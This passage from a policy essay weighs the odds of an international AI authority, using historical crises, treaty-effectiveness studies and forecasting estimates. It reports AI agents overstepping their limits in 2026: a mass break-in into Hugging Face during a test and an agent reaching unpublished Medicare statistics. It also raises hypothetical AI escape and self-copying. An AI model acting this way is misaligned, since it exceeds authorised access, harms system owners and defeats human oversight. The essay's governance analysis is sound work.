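Payment could help with companies and most smaller states. It is less promising for the two leading states, which already have the chips and models that others want. They would have to exchange concessions, and each would need to see that the other had complied before making its next concession.

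Coercion is hardest to reproduce where it matters most. In both the slave trade and the American union, it came after the strongest party had changed its own policy. This suggests that a binding AI authority depends first on politics inside the United States and China, and that pressure on other states can come later. A campaign may also not need to persuade most people in every country, since the abolitionists won with a determined minority in one country.

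Britain could give up slave-grown sugar and still use the world's strongest navy to put pressure on other countries. But a country that unilaterally stopped developing frontier AI might lose the advantage it needed to make its rivals stop.

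## Preparing for a crisis that opens the way

A disaster could change politics in Washington and Beijing much faster than a campaign like the abolitionists' could. Some researchers see little hope of an agreement on an AI authority before a disaster, so they want to prepare for the weeks after one.

### Why some researchers are waiting for a shock

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the British policy institute Chatham House, describe four barriers to agreement:

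- The United States has no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outsiders examining its model weights and training.
- International institutions lack enforcement powers and technical staff, and American withdrawals and spending cuts have weakened them further.
- Companies have far more money and information than regulators. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which is less than the major AI companies spend in a week.
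- Governments and voters increasingly disagree about basic facts, so they cannot agree on how large the risks are.

China's objection matters less for a cap on training, because inspectors can count chips without seeing any weights. The other barriers would remain.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could overcome the political obstacles to international AI governance. They have in mind a "focusing event", a rare and very visible shock such as AI failures that freeze financial markets or an AI system that escapes control. Leaders then have to decide quickly, inaction has more serious consequences, and opponents find it harder to use their vetoes. The opportunity is brief because attention moves on and opponents regroup.

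They argue that a crisis is most likely to leave a lasting institution if it hurts all the major powers about equally and has an obvious cause. It also helps if the field already has respected experts and bodies that can act. They stress that they do not want a crisis and that one could lead to bad rules if the world is badly prepared.

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, is more pessimistic about reaching any agreement before a crisis. He thinks many proposals treat AI governance as a coordination problem that a clever enough design could solve, when the main governments do not want what the others could accept. The United States, for example, needs little from other countries on AI and would distrust any Chinese-led plan.

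Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites the Biden administration's three-tier rule on chip exports. He argues that India and much of the EU barely fought over their tier, and that they would have fought hard if they had understood what was at stake.

Even a good compromise might not survive the negotiations, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on a marginal issue. Once AI became politically important, heads of government took over from the officials who had made the early compromises, and the law nearly failed. Treaty negotiations that began with deepfakes and ended with military power would run into the same problem.

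Leicht therefore expects narrow deals made in response to particular events, such as a cyberattack, the spread of a dangerous model to rogue actors, or an arms race that its leaders can no longer sustain. His best example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which addressed one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support.

Events in 2026 partly fit Leicht's argument. The United States and China agreed to talk before any disaster had occurred, which is more than his argument would suggest, but they chose a narrow bilateral arrangement of roughly the kind he expects. Middle powers have become much more interested in AI than he describes, though they still have little leverage over the two leading countries.

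### What past crises produced

The table adds dates and legal details to five crises that Wilkinson and colleagues mention.

| Crisis | International result | Time taken | Power created | Groundwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, June 1963 | 8 months | None, only a communications link | American proposal of April 1962 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification convention in force, October 1986 | 6 months | Duty to report accidents | IAEA guidelines of 1985 |
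| Attacks on the United States, September 2001 | Security Council Resolution 1373 | 17 days | Binding rules on terrorist finance for all states | A 1999 treaty on terrorist finance |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board, April 2009 | Under 7 months | Standards and peer reviews without legal force | Financial Stability Forum of 1999 |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Pandemic agreement adopted May 2025, not in force | Nearly 7 years so far | Duties on prevention and sharing | World Health Organization (WHO) and its 2005 regulations |

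The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl reactor explosion for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Experts drafted two conventions that summer, one on notification and one on assistance, and states adopted both on 26 September. States could move quickly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on what to report, and because the notification convention needed only three states to enter into force.

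The notification convention requires a government to warn others of an accident that may send radiation across a border, but it gives no one the right to inspect reactors. A separate treaty on reactor safety did not enter into force until 1996, and its members review one another's reports. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed amending that treaty to require safety upgrades at existing plants. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 members settled for a declaration that is not legally binding.

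The response to the financial crisis followed a similar pattern. G20 leaders gave an existing forum more members, a wider mandate and a new name, the Financial Stability Board. Its charter creates no legal duties. The new bank capital rules, Basel III, are also not binding until governments write them into national law, and Britain postponed most of the final package until 2027. Wilkinson and colleagues add that poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.

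In October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the hotline met an obvious need. The crisis also helped produce the treaty of August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and they completed the treaty by leaving out underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect them.

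COVID-19 is the main evidence against the idea that a crisis opens the way to new international institutions. It killed many millions of people and hurt every major economy, and the world already had the World Health Organization (WHO) and binding rules on reporting outbreaks. In May 2025, governments adopted a pandemic agreement that WHO describes as legally binding, but they left out an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them. States cannot sign the agreement until that annex is ready, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

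Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. In September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover, and some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). In November they aimed to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the agreement's original negotiators had already warned about delay.

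Wilkinson and colleagues blame the failure on arguments over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and a WHO too weak to take charge. Another explanation is that the pandemic agreement requires more of countries. A government gives up little by warning a neighbour about an accident, whereas sharing vaccines costs companies money and loses governments votes. The cases fit both explanations and are too few to decide between them. Wilkinson and colleagues also drew their conditions for success from the same cases those conditions are meant to explain.

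Groundwork seems to help but is not enough, since it existed in all five cases. None of the arrangements that states accepted within a year went beyond level 2. These crises are therefore good evidence that a shock can quickly produce a reporting system, but not that it can quickly produce inspections or limits. The IAEA's stronger inspections came about six years after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme.

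The exception is Resolution 1373, which required every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and created a committee to review what they had done. But the Security Council imposed it without asking each state to agree. The Council could do the same after an AI disaster, provided neither the United States nor China vetoed it.

A severe cyberattack may not lead states to create a new international body. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then reorganised its response to such attacks. Internationally, the attack helped clarify which targets states should leave alone, but little else changed because no institution was responsible for responding.

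### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a group that tests AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

The closest thing to an international response was Finland and Norway's September call for control of frontier AI. Its text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, also mentions AI systems exploiting vulnerabilities, which fits the break-in. The leaders who joined wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Neither the United States nor China joined, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

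The break-in probably helped the call win support, but the timing alone does not prove it, because world leaders meet at the UN every September and often issue appeals there. The break-in also cannot explain Trump and Xi's decision to hold a dialogue on AI, which they had agreed to in May. It did not visibly change the American position. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," Trump told the General Assembly about AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

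The Medicare breach is more clearly linked to Australia's diplomacy. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to unpublished statistics held by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in August but told the government only on 10 September. Australia joined the Finnish and Norwegian call on 21 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, and he used it in his UN speech to argue for safety standards.

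Pearlman writes that the government used the breach to strengthen its case for joining. That is plausible, because ministers knew about the breach when Australia joined. Public anger cannot have been the reason, because the public did not yet know. Australia had also created an Office of AI in July to oversee national standards, so it was already moving towards regulation.

The practical response was a domestic task force, which Albanese set up to find out whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and whether the law needed changing. The damage was too small to force a larger response. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and that the agent saw no individual's medical data.

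The third incident could have had much worse consequences. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and did not immediately threaten the public. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

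Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, responded by stressing its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030.

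The known international response was intelligence sharing between two allies, which was easy because their relationship predated the discovery by decades. A broader response could still follow, but there is good reason to expect secrecy, because telling a rival exactly how to break widely used encryption gives it a weapon. The Soviet Union did not face that risk when it admitted to a radioactive cloud.

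American officials also presented the episode as a matter of national leadership, and the dangerous discovery as an argument for the companies' existing arrangement with Washington. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised the White House Accord and said cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to American commercial leadership.

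### How a crisis could make agreement harder

Rivals may blame each other for a crisis, especially if a Chinese model caused damage in the United States, or the reverse, and neither government could prove whether the other had intended it. Britain and China have already argued over a prediction. In November Britain's NCSC said China was "highly likely" to use AI often for hacking by 2028. A Chinese spokeswoman accused Britain of smearing China without evidence and called for new rules at the UN, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

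A crisis can produce both cooperation and an arms race. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union accepted the hotline, but it also built more long-range missiles and had about as many as the United States by 1970. After an AI disaster, two frightened governments might set up a better emergency channel and also spend more on military AI.

Frightened governments can also write bad rules. Resolution 1373 required states to punish terrorism but didn't define it, and some governments used their new laws against political opponents. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning because he thinks the wish to punish Germany pushed expert advice aside. Historians disagree about how much the treaty contributed to the collapse of German democracy, but few would want to negotiate AI rules in a similarly punitive mood. A hurried AI treaty might ban the kind of model that caused the last accident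 and ignore more dangerous ones.

The most serious objection is that the crisis may come too late. After Chernobyl, engineers could seal the reactor, and the world's other reactors were still under control. If an AI system had copied itself onto thousands of computers, or criminals had stolen a model that could help them make a biological weapon, a treaty could not undo that. The crisis would have to be bad enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing while leaving both governments able to act.

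Nobody can arrange for such a crisis, and a series of smaller incidents may not have the same effect. Leicht thinks a wake-up call becomes less likely as officials get used to rapid progress in AI. The 2026 incidents are consistent with this, since none has led to a binding international rule. However, governments have had only days to react to the latest one.

This objection is strongest against relying on a crisis to bring about limits on training. It matters less for preparing a reporting system, which would be useful in both small and large accidents and which governments could adopt before any accident happens.

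### What a prepared text should contain

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that states prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements, settling the purpose, definitions and main duties in advance. They cite as a precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of climate-warming refrigerants to the Montreal Protocol. The United States had a full draft ready years before enough countries supported it. No crisis prompted the final agreement, so the example supports drafting early more than waiting for a disaster.

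Leicht wants short, separate proposals written in the language of the field they affect, such as labour or security policy. Exhausted leaders at what he calls "a 2am top-level crisis meeting" could then adopt one proposal without accepting the rest.

The easiest part to write is a duty to report, which might read: "A party shall notify every affected state within 72 hours of learning that an AI system developed or operated on its territory has gained unauthorised access to computers there." Australia would then have known about the Medicare breach in August, if the United States had joined and passed a law requiring companies to report. OpenAI took weeks to notice the breach, and the clause would not have shortened that delay, so the text should also require companies to keep and check records of what their agents do.

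Weaknesses in security software need a separate rule, because full disclosure would help attackers. Governments could tell one another which systems to replace without explaining the attack, much as the companies recommended the newer standards in December without naming the weak algorithms. This works only if the recipient trusts the advice. Chinese officials might hesitate to change their encryption on an American agency's advice, so experts from both countries would need to have worked together before.

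The text should also say who investigates. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest rapid-response teams from the network of testing institutes, starting with allied countries. Such teams would be quick to set up, but China is not in the network, and it would probably reject an allied team's finding that a Chinese system was to blame. A joint team would need Chinese members and an agreed right to see the logs of the system involved.

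An optional part could provide for an emergency pause, in which each government would stop the system that caused the damage, and any close copies, for 30 days. The pause would then end unless the parties renewed it. The expiry date would limit the harm from a hasty decision and make the pause easier to accept, though a company might wait out the 30 days.

Reporting could begin after three ratifications, as it did in 1986, while limits on frontier training would have to wait for both leading AI states. Meanwhile, Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to rehearse with simulated crises. These would at least show whether each government knows whom to contact. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach by writing to a department's generic email address, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

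## Estimating the odds from the historical record

A campaign for inspections or a cap on AI training could take ten years, whereas a foreign ministry can draft a reporting clause in a few weeks. Anyone planning such a campaign therefore needs a rough idea of its chances. Past attempts can provide a starting estimate, but only if the failures are counted too.

### Why famous successes mislead

Suppose governments make 100 attempts at a strong treaty and ten succeed. Historians write about all ten successes but only five of the 90 failures. Someone who reads every book will find ten successes in 15 cases and estimate a success rate of 67 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

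Most failures leave little trace, because an unfinished treaty has no headquarters or members. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that talks on a UN plastics treaty failed for a second time in August 2025, after 12 days with no progress on the text. Few people may remember those talks in twenty years, but an estimate of the odds should count them just as it counts the Montreal Protocol.

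Research on how long institutions last has the same bias. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) points out in *Death of international organizations* that scholars have written a great deal about why NATO outlived the Cold War but have rarely compared it with alliances that dissolved.

The successes can also mislead, because many are the easy treaties that Downs and colleagues warned about. Such treaties provide little evidence about one that would make an American or Chinese company abandon a training run.

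### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters use to estimate the odds. A broad class, such as all international organisations, contains hundreds of cases, but most have little in common with an AI authority. A narrow one, such as limits on a technology that rival powers were racing to develop, fits better but contains only a handful of cases.

The estimated odds can vary greatly depending on which past organisations an AI body is compared with. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts 47 international organisations on the eve of the First World War. Only two of the 19 technical ones failed to survive the war and its aftermath, compared with six of the ten economic ones and both of the security ones. An AI body that collects incident reports resembles the technical group, while one that caps training is closer to the security group, so it makes little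 sense to give both the same odds.

The most popular narrow comparison is with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it, and they draw opposite lessons from the same history:

- **The Baruch Plan.** Some authors are encouraged that governments seriously discussed giving up control of a powerful technology, and want to revive the idea. Others take its failure as a warning against any plan that would preserve one country's lead.
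- **The IAEA.** Supporters see a tested model for setting standards and inspecting. Critics reply that it has had trouble enforcing its rules, and that software is harder to track than uranium.
- **Verification.** Several authors doubt that anyone could check limits on software. Baker, by contrast, argues that the problem might become no harder than those that nuclear inspectors have solved, if inspectors concentrate on chips.

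Hatz still defends the analogy because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, shows them what is unlikely to work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but none of them lets us estimate a probability. Hatz's review also includes only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it cannot show how many researchers think the comparison is useless. And because nuclear history happened only once, we cannot observe whether it would have turned out differently under another Soviet leader.

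A more careful approach is to match cases on the features that affect whether a limit can work.

| Feature | Frontier AI | Nuclear material | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Few states at first | A few large companies | Potentially many laboratories |
| Visibility | Data centres are visible, copied models are not | Most large plants are visible | Factories and trade are visible | Poor |
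| Civilian value | Very high | Substantial, mainly electricity | Substantial, but with substitutes | High, because medicine uses the same methods |
| Private ownership | Dominant | Limited at first | Dominant | Mixed |
| Speed of change | Months | Years | Years | Years |

None of the three cases matches AI on every row, so each is a guide to only part of the problem. All three also changed more slowly than AI, which is a reason to lower any estimate based on them.

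### Do treaties achieve their aims?

The broadest study of this question is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. The team then pooled the results of the 82 better studies.

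To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a treaty appears to raise trade by 6 per cent and the standard error is 3 percentage points, Z is 2.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises findings that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associated with an increase in child labour.

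Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for a level 2 authority, which would rely on transparency. Treaties also tended to do worse when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because each country weakened the text a little.

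Trade treaties probably do better because members can withdraw concessions from a member that cheats, and because exporters press their governments to comply. Members of a human rights treaty have much less to withdraw. An AI agreement that offered chips or market access in return for inspections would share some of these advantages, but a promise to limit training with nothing offered in return would not.

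The study has several weaknesses. Its Z statistic measures how clearly an effect shows up, not how large it is. Even a 0.6 per cent rise in trade gives a Z of 2 if the standard error is 0.3 points. Trade is also easier to measure than security, because nobody can observe how many countries would have built a bomb without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective because researchers have not studied them well enough. The result for the children's convention is especially hard to interpret because almost every country has joined it, leaving few for comparison.

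Poirier and Hoffman also report that effects were larger when researchers measured them from the signing of a treaty than from ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating a treaty changes governments' attitudes. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties just after deciding to change their policies for other reasons.

### How many organisations survive, and how many do anything

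A treaty organisation can fail by closing or by carrying on without achieving much. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied closures among 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Of these, 218 (39 per cent) no longer existed by 2015. They had lasted an average of 23 years.

That figure overstates how often cooperation ended, because 61 of the 218 organisations that died had formal successors and another 40 merged with or joined other organisations. The League of Nations, for example, counts as a death although the UN took over some of its work. About 21 per cent of all the organisations disappeared without a formal successor and without merging with or joining another organisation.

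Organisations with many members lasted longer, and global ones lasted longer than regional ones. This is only weak evidence for starting an AI body with as many countries as possible, because successful organisations attract members, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes, and those that survive for a century have more time to recruit them. The results on open membership are inconsistent. Organisations open to all states survived more often, but restricted membership is associated with a lower risk of death once the statistical model accounts for region and other features.

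The data also exclude some of the most likely forms of an AI authority. An organisation needs at least three member states and a permanent office to count, so a channel between China and the United States would not qualify. Nor would bodies that other international organisations create, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. Earlier research found that such bodies ceased to exist significantly more often in the 1980s and early 1990s.

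*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examines the second kind of failure in 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as their size, distance and shared language would predict. An organisation that met but whose members traded less than that was a "zombie", and an inactive one was dead. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent zombies and 10 per cent dead.

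Gray's share of dead organisations is much lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's, mainly because Gray pools observations from many years, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni records whether each organisation still existed at the end of the period studied. In Gray's data, the same organisation can be alive in one year and a zombie in another.

Low trade is an imperfect sign of failure, because a secretariat cannot make companies export. An organisation that achieves little on trade may also find a better purpose, as the West African community ECOWAS did when it became an important peacekeeper. Gray studied only economic organisations, and Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties work best in the economic field, so AI bodies might do worse.

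Organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff could act independently and their headquarters were in a city where skilled people wanted to live. Gray used the extra pay that American diplomats receive for hardship postings to measure how attractive each city was. An AI authority would also have to compete with AI companies for staff.

Together, the two studies give a crude estimate of the chance that a new authority would still be working after ten years. Of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 561 organisations, 47 died in their first decade, so about 92 per cent survived it. About 58 per cent of Gray's surviving organisations were alive rather than zombies. Multiplying the two percentages gives 53 per cent, or roughly even odds.

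### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can now break the route to a strong authority into steps and estimate the odds of each. In the example below, the authority has level 3 or 4 powers and includes both leading AI states. The ten-year figure is close to the estimate from the two studies, and the others are guesses.

| Step | First estimate | After a crisis | If both governments fear losing control of AI | If they do not |
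|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on such an authority open | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Negotiators agree a text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Both leading states ratify | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| It enters into force in time | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| It still works after ten years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| **All five** | **2.6%** | **5.3%** | **36%** | **0.3%** |

The probabilities in the first column multiply to about 2.6 per cent. If a crisis doubled the chance of ratification, the result would rise to about 5 per cent, but an authority would still be unlikely because the other four steps would be no easier.

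The crisis might not happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event did occur, the median expert thought it equally likely to come before or after 2035, which implies roughly a 31 per cent chance by 2035. Weighting the first two columns accordingly gives 3.4 per cent. This assumes that every such event would double the odds of ratification, though an accident that killed 50 people might well have no effect on the Senate.

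A serious weakness of this method is that the steps are linked, so each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, governments that have finished negotiating an inspection treaty have shown that they want one, so they are much more likely to ratify it than governments in general.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that both governments come to fear losing control of AI. The averages of the last two columns, weighted 30 to 70, are almost exactly the first estimates. But the overall chance of success is about 11 per cent, four times the original answer, because the favourable conditions tend to occur together.

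Small errors also compound. If each of the five initial estimates is a fifth below the true value, the correct overall probability is 8 per cent, not 2.6. The error grows with the number of steps, so slightly pessimistic estimates can make almost any project look hopeless if it is divided into enough of them.

The chain also describes only one route. The two governments might instead make an executive agreement that avoids the Senate, or pass matching national laws and let each other's experts check them. If a second route had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one route would succeed would be about 7.5 per cent. But the same distrust could block both, so the second route would add less.

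So 2.6 per cent is a poor forecast, but the calculation is still useful for finding the weakest step, which here is ratification. This suggests that more effort should go into winning over senators than into refining the text.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, has several relevant questions. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* concerns whether both countries will sign such a treaty, and does not require ratification. *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) concerns a body "for oversight of transformative AI systems".

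| Event | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China are party to a treaty | Autumn 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| US and China are party to a treaty | About August 2025 | 16% | 25% | Not given |
| US and China sign a treaty | Late 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| US and China sign a treaty | About August 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| An agency like the IAEA exists | Early 2025 or before | 50% | Not asked | Not asked |

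Metaculus forecasts were more pessimistic in *Forecasting AI Futures*, in summer 2025, than they had been in autumn 2024. The later figure for being party to a treaty came from 140 people, but the one for signing came from only two, so the fall in the signing row means little.

An agency would not need to include both leading AI states, so the 50 per cent forecast for one may be less overoptimistic than it looks next to the other figures. The 69 forecasters also disagreed widely, with a range of 20 to 65 per cent. A treaty that only monitors AI could likewise be much weaker than the authority in the five-step example, and would not have to last ten years. The first three steps alone give 7.5 per cent, which is closer to the 16 per cent on Metaculus. All these forecasts are more than a year old and predate both WAICO's founding and the Chinese-American incident channel.

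A narrower question on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, shows how much the wording matters. *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) requires the two countries to issue a joint official statement by the end of 2027 that names a specific set of tests. An automated forecast in April 2026 put the chance at 7 per cent, but nobody had traded on the question, so the forecast is weak evidence.

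The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed its members and partner institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents rated how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, on a scale from zero (each major country has its own competing framework) to 100 (all major countries follow common rules with enforcement). The median answer was 29, which is a prediction of how fragmented governance will be, not a 29 per cent chance of a global authority.

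Respondents thought a binding multilateral agreement was most likely to start with one between the United States and China. More than 70 per cent said that a serious accident would make governance more coherent. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, write that 70 per cent called an accident the most likely trigger for change, which is a stronger claim than the survey results support. The sample was also narrow, since 84 per cent of those who gave a location were in North America.

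Experts are more confident that governments will act domestically. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on first release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it showed that the government was willing to restrict a frontier model quickly without a treaty.

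### Signs that should change an estimate

How far a new event should move an estimate depends on how much more likely the event is if an authority will be created than if it won't. Suppose the starting estimate is 2.6 per cent, and Washington and Beijing begin notifying each other of large training runs. If they are four times as likely to do this in a future that leads to an authority as in one that doesn't, the estimate should rise to about 10 per cent.

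Several other developments should raise it:

- Either leading state offers a concession that costs it something, such as looser chip controls or access to a commercial data centre.
- American and Chinese experts test the same unreleased model and agree on the result.
- Senators from both parties support a specific inspection text, not just "international cooperation".
- A new body gets its own technical staff and a budget that no single member can cut off.

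Other developments should lower it:

- One government fails to answer the incident channel during a real emergency.
- Developers learn to train frontier models on small or scattered groups of chips, which would increase the number of producers and make them harder to see.
- Either government concludes that it has a decisive and lasting lead.
- A body meets less often than it used to. A policy brief that Gray wrote for the United Nations University in August 2026 recommends comparing an organisation's activity with its own past, to distinguish a temporary lull from real decline.

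A member's withdrawal is harder to interpret. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's death, but that the departure of a dominant regional power can lead the other members to reform it. If the United States left the network of testing institutes, the most useful evidence would be whether American companies kept giving the remaining members access to their models.

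More signatures on a declaration should barely change the estimate.
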